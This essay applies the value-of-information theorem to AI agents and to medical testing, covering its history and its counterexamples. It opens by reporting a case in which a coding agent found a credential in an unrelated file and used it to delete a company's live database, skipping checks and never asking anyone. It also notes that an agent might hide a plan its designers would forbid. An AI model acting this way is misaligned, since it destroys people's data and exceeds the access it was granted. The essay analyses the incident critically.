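# When an agent has reason to know the truth about its own plans

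## Agents, plans and the uses of information

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among possible acts in light of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a piece of software that can send commands as well as produce text. A plan is the act, or series of acts, that the agent intends to carry out. An agent can often check whether its plan is good before acting, but checking usually takes time or other resources. Decision theorists treat checking as another act, worth doing if it leads to better choices. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, took up the question of when to gather evidence later. Pettigrew (2024) writes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that they typically started from the evidence a person already had and left the gathering of evidence to practical reason. People who build AI agents now face the same question, because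 their systems act on live databases and accounts.

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It hit a credential problem in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a volume, a block of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It found a token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume, which held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

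The founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were deleted too. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that the company has since recovered all the data.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and Financial Express printed the agent's statement at length in *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. The statement lists checks the agent had skipped. It had not looked up whether the staging and live environments shared the volume's identifier, read Railway's documentation on this, or asked anyone. Live Science warns that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and in the conversation, so the statement is poor evidence of what went on inside the model before the command. It is better evidence of which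 checks the agent could have made, since those were available regardless of what was happening inside the model.

Two terms are needed to work out what such a check would have been worth. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In an example with invented figures, an agent in Cursor's position distinguishes three possibilities and can either delete the volume at once or stop and ask a human.

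| Possibility | Credence | Utility of deleting | Utility of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only staging uses the volume, and deleting it clears the fault | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Only staging uses the volume, and deleting it does not clear the fault | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| The live database is on the volume | 0.1 | −1,000 | 6 |

The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in it. Deleting comes to 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1,000), which is −94. Asking comes to 6, so an agent that maximises expected utility asks. If the odds between the top two rows stay at two to one, deleting without checking has the higher expected utility only when the agent's credence in the bottom row is below about one in 1,500, which is a lot of confidence for a guess about someone else's storage.

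The agent could first look up the volume's identifier and then update its credences by conditionalisation, the standard rule for new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this rule into simple steps. The agent sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. If the lookup shows that only staging uses the volume, the bottom row goes to zero and the top and middle rows rise to about 0.67 and 0.33, so the top row is still twice as likely as the middle one. Deleting then has an expected utility of about 6.7, which is higher than that of asking. If the lookup shows that the live database uses the volume, deleting is ruled out. A theorem gives conditions under which free information of this kind never makes the choice worse in expectation.

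Cursor's agent need not have contained anything corresponding to this table. Expected utility theory is a standard for choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists serious challenges to it, including risk aversion and probabilities too vague to express as a single number.

The lookup's value depends mostly on one entry in the table, the −1,000 for losing the live database, and that entry comes from the agent's goal. An agent that cares only about clearing the fault would not count this loss. If deletion clears the fault equally often whichever volume this is, then deleting is better for that agent than asking, whatever the lookup shows. The lookup cannot change its choice and is therefore worth nothing to it.

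People value some things instrumentally, or for the sake of something else. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in a passage quoted by the blog Dissoi Blogoi (2007), gives tools, money and chores as the standard examples. People value other things for their own sake, and they can value information in either way. Pettigrew's example of instrumental value is a weather forecast, which you consult because you have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. But he points out that credences also represent the world, and can do that well or badly even if no decision ever depends on them. Someone may want to know how the world is without having a decision to make.

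### What there is to learn about a plan

"The truth about the plan" covers at least four different matters, and a check that settles one of them can leave the rest open.

An agent most obviously has reason to know whether its plan will achieve its goal. For Cursor's agent, that meant whether deleting the volume would fix the credential problem. An agent also has reason to know what else its plan will do, since the deletion might have fixed the problem and still taken down a company's bookings. Abdelwahab calls these wider effects the "blast radius" and thinks agents often have a wrong model of it or none. He says a person running a command knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things, even where the same command works on both. He works for Railway, whose interface ran the deletion immediately and offered no undo, so he has some interest in blaming the agent, though he also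 describes what Railway got wrong and has changed.

Another question is what the agent's designers would think of the plan. "Designers" loosely means the people who build an agent, set its instructions and answer for what it does. In this case, Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS shared that role. According to the agent's own statement, its rules forbade destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code, unless the user had explicitly asked for them. A call to Railway's storage service is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule would obviously still have objected, but to recognize this, an agent has to consider the rule's purpose or ask someone.

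A plan can work and break nothing, yet still be unwelcome to the designers. Suppose the volume had served only staging and the fault had cleared. The agent would still have taken a token that Crane had created for managing web domains and used it to delete storage, which nobody had told it to do. Crane could reasonably have minded. Designers can also be wrong about the facts. Crane said he had no idea that the token could delete volumes, so if the agent had asked him only whether it might use the token, a yes would have been good evidence about his wishes but not about the danger.

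An agent might also want to learn what it will do or want later. This can matter when a plan has several stages. Pettigrew discusses a detective whose full inquiry would take a couple of weeks, in which she would view the crime scene, run the forensic tests, take statements and search the suspects' homes. She can now choose only the first step, and to value it she has to estimate how likely she is to take the next ones. He compares this to a course of dental work in which some individual procedures leave the patient worse off. Starting makes sense if the patient is confident enough of finishing and wouldn't be left too badly off if the work were cut short.

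Software agents face the same problem. Deleting a volume in order to rebuild it makes sense only if the agent then rebuilds it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse, where a person would stop and ask for help. This is a platform operator's impression, offered without figures, but if it is right, how an agent is likely to act after an error bears on whether to risk the error. An agent's goal can also change before it finishes a plan, because a user gives it new instructions or a developer retrains the model.

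### Acquiring, preserving and sharing

An agent can run a check to get information, keep that information, and tell others about it. These are separate acts. People tend to group them under "wanting to know the truth", which is often harmless, but a reason for one is not necessarily a reason for the others.

Information takes work to preserve because records decay. Pettigrew gives the example of a traveller who packed a favourite hot sauce three days ago. When she saw it go into the bag, she was entitled to a credence of perhaps 99% that it was there. Today she has only the memory of seeing it, and memory is less reliable than sight, so she is entitled to perhaps only 90%. It may be rational for her to open the bag and look again, even though she would learn nothing she didn't once know. An agent that writes a log avoids having to check again. Maintaining a sensor is also a way of preserving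 information, although it protects the agent's access to facts it has yet to learn.

How long an agent has reason to preserve information depends on what it cares about. Pettigrew notes that someone who cares only about one decision should stop inquiring once nothing more she could learn with the resources she has would change her choice. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares only about one decision has no use for the log afterwards, though the people who have to repair the damage may need it badly. The PocketOS database was also a store of preserved information. Its reservations were of no use to an agent trying to get past a login fault, but without them rental firms could not find the records of customers arriving to pick up cars. Before Railway restored the data, Crane's team was piecing it together from payment records, calendars and emails.

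Using information and sharing it don't always go together. A laboratory technician reports results she will never use, because others will. An agent that has found out that its designers would forbid its plan, and still wants the plan to go ahead, has used the information and has a motive to keep it to itself. Information that has been written down can also fail to reach the people who need it. Crane complained that Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but in a place where he had not come across it, so the information didn't help PocketOS.

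An agent normally has to tell its designers what a plan is before it can find out, rather than guess, what they think of it.

### Two doctors and one test

*Honest epistemic practice* means seeking, weighing and recording evidence by its bearing on a question, whichever answer it favours. *Goal-conditioned information seeking* means choosing what to learn by how much one expects it to advance one's goal. Neither phrase is an established term, so these are working definitions, and another writer might reasonably draw the distinction differently.

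A patient has a fever and a sore throat. A swab will show whether the infection is bacterial or viral, and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Dr Brandt orders the swab because she wants to know what the patient has. Dr Rao, in the same position, orders it only to choose a treatment. Both read the result carefully, because a misreading would spoil Brandt's diagnosis and hurt Rao's patient. Someone who saw only the order forms could not tell which doctor had which reason.

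Rao and Brandt act differently when more information would not change the treatment. If the patient is allergic to every antibiotic the clinic could prescribe, Rao cancels the swab because no result would alter what she does, but Brandt still wants it. If the swab comes back viral, Brandt would like to know which virus, while Rao has no need to know because she will recommend rest in any case. If the laboratory writes two weeks later, after the patient has recovered, to say that it mixed up two samples, Brandt corrects the chart. The treatment is over and gives Rao no reason to correct it, so unless she has some other reason, the wrong result stays there for the next doctor to read.

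Rao is being honest. She doesn't favour any of the possible results or distort what she reads, and she may be as careful as Brandt while the decision is open. But the answer interests her only until she has decided. Most doctors are a mixture of the two, and Pettigrew's framework allows for this. A person can decide how much practical benefit a gain in accuracy is worth, then ask whether a given test is worth having overall.

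## Why free information is worth having

Dr Rao orders a test when the result might change what she does. Even a free test can leave her worse off, though everything she learns from it is true. Pettigrew gives the example of someone deciding whether to go outside, who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. Suppose it is windy, and she learns only that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so she goes out and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in.

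By the value-of-information theorem, an agent who learns free information before choosing does at least as well on average as if she had chosen without it. The average is taken over everything she might learn, weighted by her own credences, so the information can still leave her worse off on a particular day.

### One test, worked in full

Suppose Rao's next patient may have a dangerous infection, and her credence that he is sick is 0.1. The utilities are invented.

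| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 100 |

Treatment raises a sick patient's utility from 0 to 80, but its side effects lower a healthy patient's from 100 to 90. If Rao has no test, treating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 90 = 89, and not treating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she sends the patient home.

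She now has a free test that is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. Of a thousand patients like this one, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. The test is positive for 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. So half of the 180 who test positive are sick, compared with only 10 of the 820 who test negative.

| Result | Chance of the result | Credence in sickness afterwards | Expected utility of treating | Expected utility of not treating |
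|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | 0.5 | 85 | 50 |
| Negative | 0.82 | about 0.012 | about 89.9 | about 98.8 |

Rao will treat after a positive result and not after a negative one. Her expected value before running the test is therefore 0.18 × 85 + 0.82 × 98.8, or 96.3. Sending the patient home untested was worth 90, so the test is worth 6.3.

The whole gain comes from the positive results. Of the thousand patients, ninety who are sick get a treatment they would have missed, a gain of 80 each. Another ninety who are healthy get side effects and no benefit, a loss of 10 each. Averaged over all the patients, that is a gain of 7.2 and a loss of 0.9. The ten sick patients who test negative go untreated, as they would have without the test. The ninety healthy patients who test positive are like the woman who went out in the wind. The test made them worse off, but Rao was still right to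 run it because she couldn't have known who they would be.

With a perfect test she would treat every sick patient and no healthy ones, giving an expected utility of 98. Perfect information is therefore worth 8 to her, and no test for this infection can be worth more. Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, in *The principle of total evidence reprised*, calculate the same quantity for a judge choosing between two hypotheses, and take it as the most the judge should pay for further evidence.

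### The proof

In what follows, *a* is an act, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the possible results. P(*e*) is the agent's present credence that result *e* will come up. EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of *a*, calculated with the credences she will have after learning *e*.

The expected utility of an act now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

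EU(*a*) = P(*e*₁) × EU(*a* | *e*₁) + P(*e*₂) × EU(*a* | *e*₂) + …

For not treating, this is 0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 98.8, which is 90, as before. The equation holds because the agent conditionalises, so her credences after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, average out to her current credences.

Let *a*\* be the act she would choose without learning anything. Whatever result comes up, she can still do *a*\*. The best act after result *e* therefore has an expected utility of at least EU(*a*\* | *e*), since *a*\* is one of the acts she is choosing from. This is true of every result, so it stays true when she multiplies by the chance of each result and adds up:

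P(*e*₁) × max EU(*a* | *e*₁) + P(*e*₂) × max EU(*a* | *e*₂) + … ≥ P(*e*₁) × EU(*a*\* | *e*₁) + P(*e*₂) × EU(*a*\* | *e*₂) + …

Here "max" means the figure for the best act after that result. The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing. By the earlier equation, the right side is EU(*a*\*), the expected utility of choosing now, which completes the proof.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the calculations for choosing now and for waiting differ only in the order of two operations, taking the maximum and adding up over the results. An agent who chooses now has to pick one act to cover every result, while one who waits can pick a different act for each result or the same act every time.

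According to Pettigrew, the gain is more than zero exactly when the agent has some positive credence that she will get a result after which *a*\* is no longer among the best acts. For Rao, the positive result meets this condition. It isn't enough for a result to change her credences, bring another act level with *a*\*, or reassure her. After a negative result she expects 98.8 from not treating, up from 90, but that rise doesn't count toward the test's value, because she was going to send the patient home anyway.

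Pettigrew takes a second explanation of why the theorem holds from the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Pettigrew applies it to the choice between learning and not learning. Whatever Rao learns, she will then think the act she chooses at least as good as the one she would have chosen without learning it. If she will be content to have learned whichever result comes up, she should be content to learn now.

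### From Hosiasson to Good

Philosophers arrived at the theorem through a puzzle about probability. In 1957 A. J. Ayer used a bet on a horse called Eclipse to attack the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything the bettor knows. Both figures are correct, so why should the bettor use the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle back at least to C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Keynes called a version of it "highly perplexing".

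Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published the first answer in a 1931 article. Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coloured coins. Two fifths of the coins are red and land heads 80% of the time. The rest are blue and land heads 30% of the time, so the average for the whole bag is 50%. Suppose someone bets one unit at even odds on each toss. If she can't see the colours, she expects to break even whichever way she bets. If she can see them, she bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects to win 0.48 units a toss.

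Hosiasson gave two arguments that free information is worth having. If coins of each colour land heads exactly as often as the bettor's probabilities imply, a bettor who sees more will win at least as much over the whole series as one who sees less. But Hosiasson didn't think probabilities had to match frequencies, so she also showed, without assuming that they do, that the better-informed bettor's *expected* winnings are at least as large. She considered only a run of bets from a fixed list, but Torsell finds that her core mathematics is the same as in the later proofs.

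Frank Ramsey had a proof before her, in a two-page manuscript from the 1920s that was published only after his death, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). His argument is geometrical, and Rao's figures can illustrate it. A graph shows, for each credence Rao might have that the patient is sick, the expected utility of whichever act is then best. It starts at 100, falls steeply to about 88.9 at a credence of one ninth, where treating becomes the better act, and then falls gently to 80. The test will move Rao from a credence of 0.1 either up to 0.5 or down to about 0.012. A straight line joining the points on the graph at those two credences is at 96.3 when the credence is 0.1, while the graph is at 90. The gap of 6.3 is the value of the test. The graph can only bend upwards, so a straight line drawn this way can never pass below it.

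Ramsey concluded that the gain is positive unless the evidence is completely irrelevant. This doesn't hold for Rao because her options are more limited. Ramsey's agent can adjust her act by any small amount, as a doctor might adjust a dose, so any shift in her credence changes the best act a little. Rao can only treat or not treat, so a small shift in her credence may be of no use to her.

David Blackwell's "Comparison of Experiments" (1951) became the standard reference in economics, and Pettigrew says it extends the theorem considerably. Savage proved the theorem independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", although Good credited earlier textbooks with part of it.

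Good was replying to Ayer, and his title refers to Rudolf Carnap's rule that anyone working out a probability should use all the evidence they have. Good applied his theorem to this rule, although the theorem seems to be about whether to gather more evidence. He compared evidence already in hand to a written record and argued that looking something up in a record is an observation like any other, so the theorem covers it if the lookup is free.

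Taroni and colleagues apply this to a murder trial in Venice. The court convicted a suspect after a laboratory reported the victim's DNA on a necklace from the suspect's flat. An earlier laboratory had found no DNA on it. A fingermark in the victim's blood matched neither the suspect nor the victim, and shoe marks matched none of the suspect's shoes. The tests had already been done, so considering all the results would have cost almost nothing, but according to Taroni and colleagues the court relied on the one DNA result. They quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who held that cost should be the only reason for excluding evidence. Lindley knew that English law also excluded evidence for other reasons, for instance evidence of bad character, and he acknowledged that he might have forgotten some material fact in applying the theory to the courts.

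### The treatment threshold

Rao should treat once her credence in sickness is high enough for treating to have the higher expected utility. Doctors call the crossing point the treatment threshold or therapeutic threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first described it in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

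threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy one loses. Here B is 80 − 0 and H is 100 − 90, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. Rao's 10% was just below it, which is why she sent the patient home by such a small margin.

Suppose the infection is much rarer, and her credence before the test is 0.1%. Of 10,000 such patients, 10 are sick. Nine of them test positive, along with 999 healthy people. A positive result raises her credence almost ninefold, but only to 0.9%, far below the 11% threshold. She would send the patient home whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to her, although it is as accurate as before. A perfect test would still be worth 0.08.

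Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the range of credences in which a test is worth running. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy and the utilities. Using the formulas in de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Rao's testing threshold is 1/73, about 1.4%, and her test-treatment threshold is 9/17, about 53%. The test is worth most, about 7.1, when her credence is one ninth, the point at which she has no preference between treating and not treating.

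The same thresholds determine whether Rao should test again. After a negative result, her credence is 1/82, below the testing threshold, so a second test of the same kind is worthless. After a positive result, it is 50%, just inside the range where testing is worthwhile. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, a negative second result would bring her credence back down to 10%, and she would not treat. But planning this second test adds only 0.09 to the 96.3 she could already expect. Pettigrew also credits Hosiasson with proving the more general result that more free information is never worse in expectation, though the gain can be almost zero.

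Doctors often don't follow the formula. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. One explanation they offer is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The participants' intuitive answer was 52.5%, so cost and regret account for only part of the gap. The doctors may care about things the calculation leaves out, or they may not be maximising expected utility. Either way, the threshold they use affects which tests are useful to them. A doctor who won't treat below 60% has no use for Rao's test on Rao's first patient, since a positive result would raise her estimate only to 50%.

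The thresholds also depend on treating the test result as a yes or no. Mungan notes in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests return a number or a grade, and that the best cut-off varies with how likely the disease was before testing. He argues that doctors who ignore this will test too little. For the rare infection, an extremely high reading might raise Rao's estimate above the one-ninth threshold, although a "positive" result alone could not.

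### Auditing a plan

The same table works for an agent deciding whether to check its own plan. Here "sick" means the plan is flawed, and "treat" means to revise it.

| | Plan is flawed | Plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the plan | 80 | 90 |
| Carry it out unchanged | 0 | 100 |

Revising a flawed plan recovers most of its value, but revising a sound one wastes some effort. An agent that is 90% confident in its plan would carry it out if it had no way to check. If it can get a free audit that is right nine times in ten, it should take the audit and revise the plan only if the audit finds a flaw. Half of the plans it revises will have been sound. The audit is still worth 6.3 in the agent's own utility, so the agent has reason to give up some utility to get it. An agent whose goals differ from its designers' may disagree with them about which plans are flawed.

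The thresholds apply here too. An agent that is more than about 98.6% confident that its plan is sound has no reason to run this audit. That is fine if its confidence is justified. But if an agent is 99.9% confident in plans of which one in ten is flawed, it will skip the audit and forgo an average gain of 6.3 per plan. The theorem takes the agent's credences as given, whether or not they are accurate. Proving that a better-informed agent will do better over a long series, and not just expect to, requires something like Hosiasson's assumption that credences match frequencies.

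The value of a check also depends on what the agent could do without it. In the table for Cursor's agent, asking a human was worth 6 and deleting the volume blind was worth −94. If the agent looks up the volume's identifier first, deletes if only staging uses it and asks otherwise, it can expect 6.6. The lookup is worth only 0.6 because the theorem compares it with the best choice the agent could make without it. That choice was to stop and ask, which would also have saved the database. Compared with deleting blind, as Cursor's agent actually did, the lookup would have been worth about 100.

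### The premises

The proof relies on the following premises, several of which Skyrms made explicit. A rational agent may have reason to turn down free information if one of them fails.

- The information is free. Getting it costs no money, time or effort, or anything else the agent cares about.
- The options are the same after learning as before, and so is what each would lead to in each state of the world. If the laboratory took so long that treatment came too late, Rao would have lost the option that made the test worth running.
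- The agent will conditionalise on what it learns and then choose the best act by its new credences. It must also be certain beforehand that it will do this, since otherwise it can't count on the gain.
- The agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.
- The states are independent of the acts. Whether the patient is already sick doesn't depend on what Rao does, and her choice gives her no evidence about it.
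- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each possible state, and the agent learns the true one. False positives are compatible with this. What Rao learns is that the test came back positive, and that is true even if the patient is healthy.

The theorem also holds under a weaker premise about updating. Conditionalising assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it observes, but often it doesn't, as when someone sees a colour in bad light. Graves (1989) extended the theorem to observations that only make something more probable. Skyrms goes further and drops almost every assumption about what the agent observes. His version requires the agent to trust its future credences. For example, its current credence in rain, given that its later credence in rain will be 0.7, must also be 0.7.

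## When a rational agent declines free information

For each premise of the value-of-information theorem, philosophers and economists have found cases in which it fails. In these cases, the agent has reason to turn down true information even though it takes no money or time to get.

### When knowing changes what an option is worth

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense. She could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, but that would spoil the novel and she would then read the biography instead, so she does better to choose without the summary.

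The summary wasn't free, because it lowered the value of one of her options, and the theorem covers only information that leaves those values unchanged. This restriction makes the theorem harder to apply. The novel would be equally enjoyable whoever the villain was, but knowing who it is makes the novel less enjoyable for her. An agent therefore can't tell whether information is free from its content and price alone. It also has to ask whether anything it cares about depends on its own ignorance.

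Some patients decline medical tests for a similar reason. Dr Rao's test was worth 6.3 to her first patient, and it comes back positive 18% of the time. If a positive result would also cause him distress of more than 35 on the same scale, and a negative one would bring no relief, he should decline, because 0.18 × 35 is 6.3. But if his worry is proportional to his credence that he is sick, it gives him no reason to decline. His credences after the two possible results, weighted by their chances, average out to his present one, so he can expect as much worry with the test as without it. Worry gives him a reason to decline only if the expected distress from bad news is greater than the expected relief from good news.

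Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, is a well-known example. The child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of having inherited it, and a genetic test can show whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, although it costs them little. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it decided differently, so the test could have changed what some of the untested people did. Oster and her colleagues suggest that people avoid the test because they enjoy expecting a good future, and are willing to make somewhat worse decisions to keep doing so.

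Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* mentions that patients may also avoid information because they mistrust doctors or fear bad news, and cites a 2017 review of information avoidance by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein for the point that information can feel bad. Neth himself suggests that patients may expect themselves or their doctors to read too much into a result. For example, if a blood marker has risen since the last test but is still in the normal range, the patient may mistake random variation for a trend and ask for another test that he doesn't need.

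An agent that felt no dread would have no reason to fear bad news in itself. It could still worry that someone else would use the result against it, or that it would misread the result.

### When others respond to what one knows

Two farmers each have one field, and they know that a storm will destroy one of the two, with equal probability. A field that survives yields a harvest of 100. If the farmers agree beforehand to share whatever survives, each is sure of 50. Suppose that the utility of a harvest is its square root, so that losing a harvest of 50 hurts more than gaining another 50 helps. Sharing is then worth about 7.1 to each farmer, and not sharing is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. If a perfect forecast tells them both which field the storm will hit before they have agreed, the farmer whose field will survive refuses to share. Before the forecast, both farmers should therefore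 prefer not to hear it. Public information can make insurance impossible, because people can only insure against what they don't yet know. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971.

Information can also hurt the side that receives it and help the other. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. In the original version they choose simultaneously, but in the altered version one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own. Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the follower can see the leader's output, the leader produces 6, knowing that the follower's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, the leader earns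 18, and the follower earns 9.

Looking wouldn't have hurt her if she had done it secretly. A leader who thought she couldn't see his output would have produced 4, and her best response would have been 4, as before. She loses because he knows she will see his output. From her point of view, the leader's output is part of the state of the world, and it depends on whether she is going to look. So the premise that the states are independent of her acts fails.

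Neither farmer makes a mistake in these cases, nor does the follower. Two programs setting output for their owners would have the same reasons.

### Doubting one's own later judgment

The proof requires the agent to be *certain* that she will conditionalise. Neth points out that this is a stronger requirement than that she actually conditionalise. Someone who has always updated correctly can still doubt that she will next time. She may have read about common reasoning errors or seen her friends make them, and a stroke could impair anyone's judgment. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction too.

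In his simplest example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can decline to bet or bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She may watch the first toss before deciding. The first toss is no evidence about the second, so if she were sure of reasoning well, watching would be useless but harmless. But she thinks she might commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 90% confident of tails, and she would bet. By her present credences, that bet loses 50 cents on average. If she gives the fallacy a 10% chance, watching the toss costs her 5 cents on average.

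Rao's test for the rare infection has the same structure, since she should send the patient home even after a positive result. Suppose she thinks she might forget how rare the infection is when she sees a positive result, and treat the patient. If she did so every time, then out of 10,000 patients she would treat 999 healthy people, losing 10 on each, and 9 sick people, gaining 80 on each, for a net loss of about 0.93 per patient tested. Any chance that she will react this way makes the test harmful rather than just useless.

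Ann can also have reason to refuse useful information. Suppose she doesn't know whether the coin is biased, and after seeing heads she should be two-thirds confident that the next toss will land heads. She can now bet $1 on heads at even odds, or take a riskier bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she updates correctly, she will take the even bet, which is worth a third of a dollar to her. If she overreacts, she will take the riskier bet, which by her present credences loses $2 on average. (Neth has her become 90% confident when she overreacts, but the two bets are equally good at exactly 90%, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) She should watch the first toss if she thinks her chance of overreacting is less than one in seven, and otherwise she should look away.

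Suppose an agent is less than certain that she will conditionalise, and her possible errors are unrelated to which act is really best. Neth proves that, if outcomes can have any utility, any such agent should refuse free information for some choice. He also proves that, under the same assumption about errors, such doubts never make information more valuable. These results matter for AI because some models in which an AI agent gains by deferring to people rely on the theorem. But an agent with slight doubts should still accept most free information, because the exceptions may be rare or involve unusual bets.

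Neth uses the same idea to explain why teachers mark essays without seeing the names, and why some investors avoid checking their shares every day. It also gives people a reason to avoid a manipulative speaker who says only true things.

Ann could do better than looking away if she had a way to bind herself. Before the first toss, she could tell a broker to put $1 on whichever side comes up. She would then benefit from the information without the risk of overreacting to it. Neth compares her to Odysseus, who wanted to protect himself from the Sirens' song. In the myth, Odysseus hears the song while tied to the mast, and his crew block their ears. Refusing information, as the crew do, is the right choice for agents who cannot bind themselves.

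An agent can have a similar problem even if her credences are faultless and she is certain to update them correctly, because what she wants may change. Suppose a patient recovering from an illness may be tempted by a drink tomorrow. The pleasure is worth 4, and the later harm is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Today she counts the harm in full, but she knows that tomorrow she will count it at half. If she learns nothing, tomorrow she will expect a harm of 10, count it as 5, and refuse the drink. If she learns that the harm is 6, she will count it as 3 and accept, which is a loss of 2 by today's standards. If she learns that the harm is 14, she will refuse, as she would have anyway. She therefore expects to lose 1 by finding out, so today she has reason not to ask her doctor.

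### Caution about risk

Under Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013), an agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes just because they are the worst, which expected utility theory does not allow. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example in which this extra weight leads an agent to refuse free information.

| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
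|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent values a lottery by starting with its worst outcome and adding each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by the *square* of her chance of doing at least that well. Lottery A comes to 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)², or about 0.28. Lottery B comes to −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so she chooses A.

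Suppose she can first find out, for free, whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing and her choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the chances of states 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 and 2/3. Lottery A is then worth about 1.11 to her and B about 1.22, so she chooses B. She declines the information because she can foresee that it would lead her to choose B whenever the choice matters, and she currently values B half as much as A.

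The squaring causes the reversal. Ruling out state 3 doubles her chance of winning 4, but it quadruples the weight she gives that chance, from 1/9 to 4/9.

Many people seem to be cautious in something like this way. In a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953, people often prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

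Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare an agent who cares about the spread of her possible outcomes to a government that wants incomes to be fairly equal across the whole country. If the government sets the best tax for each region separately, incomes in different regions may end up further apart than it wants. Similarly, if the agent chooses the best act after each result, she may not get the spread she wants.

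Some decision theorists think this counts against the risk-weighted theory, because it seems absurd to pay to avoid free information. Neth replies that people who maximise expected utility will do the same if they doubt their own updating, so the objection gives little support to expected utility theory over the risk-weighted theory. His reply is only partly successful, because Ann declines since she fears making a mistake, whereas the cautious agent declines even though she is certain she will make none, either before or after learning.

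### Imprecise credences

An agent may be unable to put a single number on her credence. In an example that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone with imprecise credences might say only that the chance of drawing black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3.

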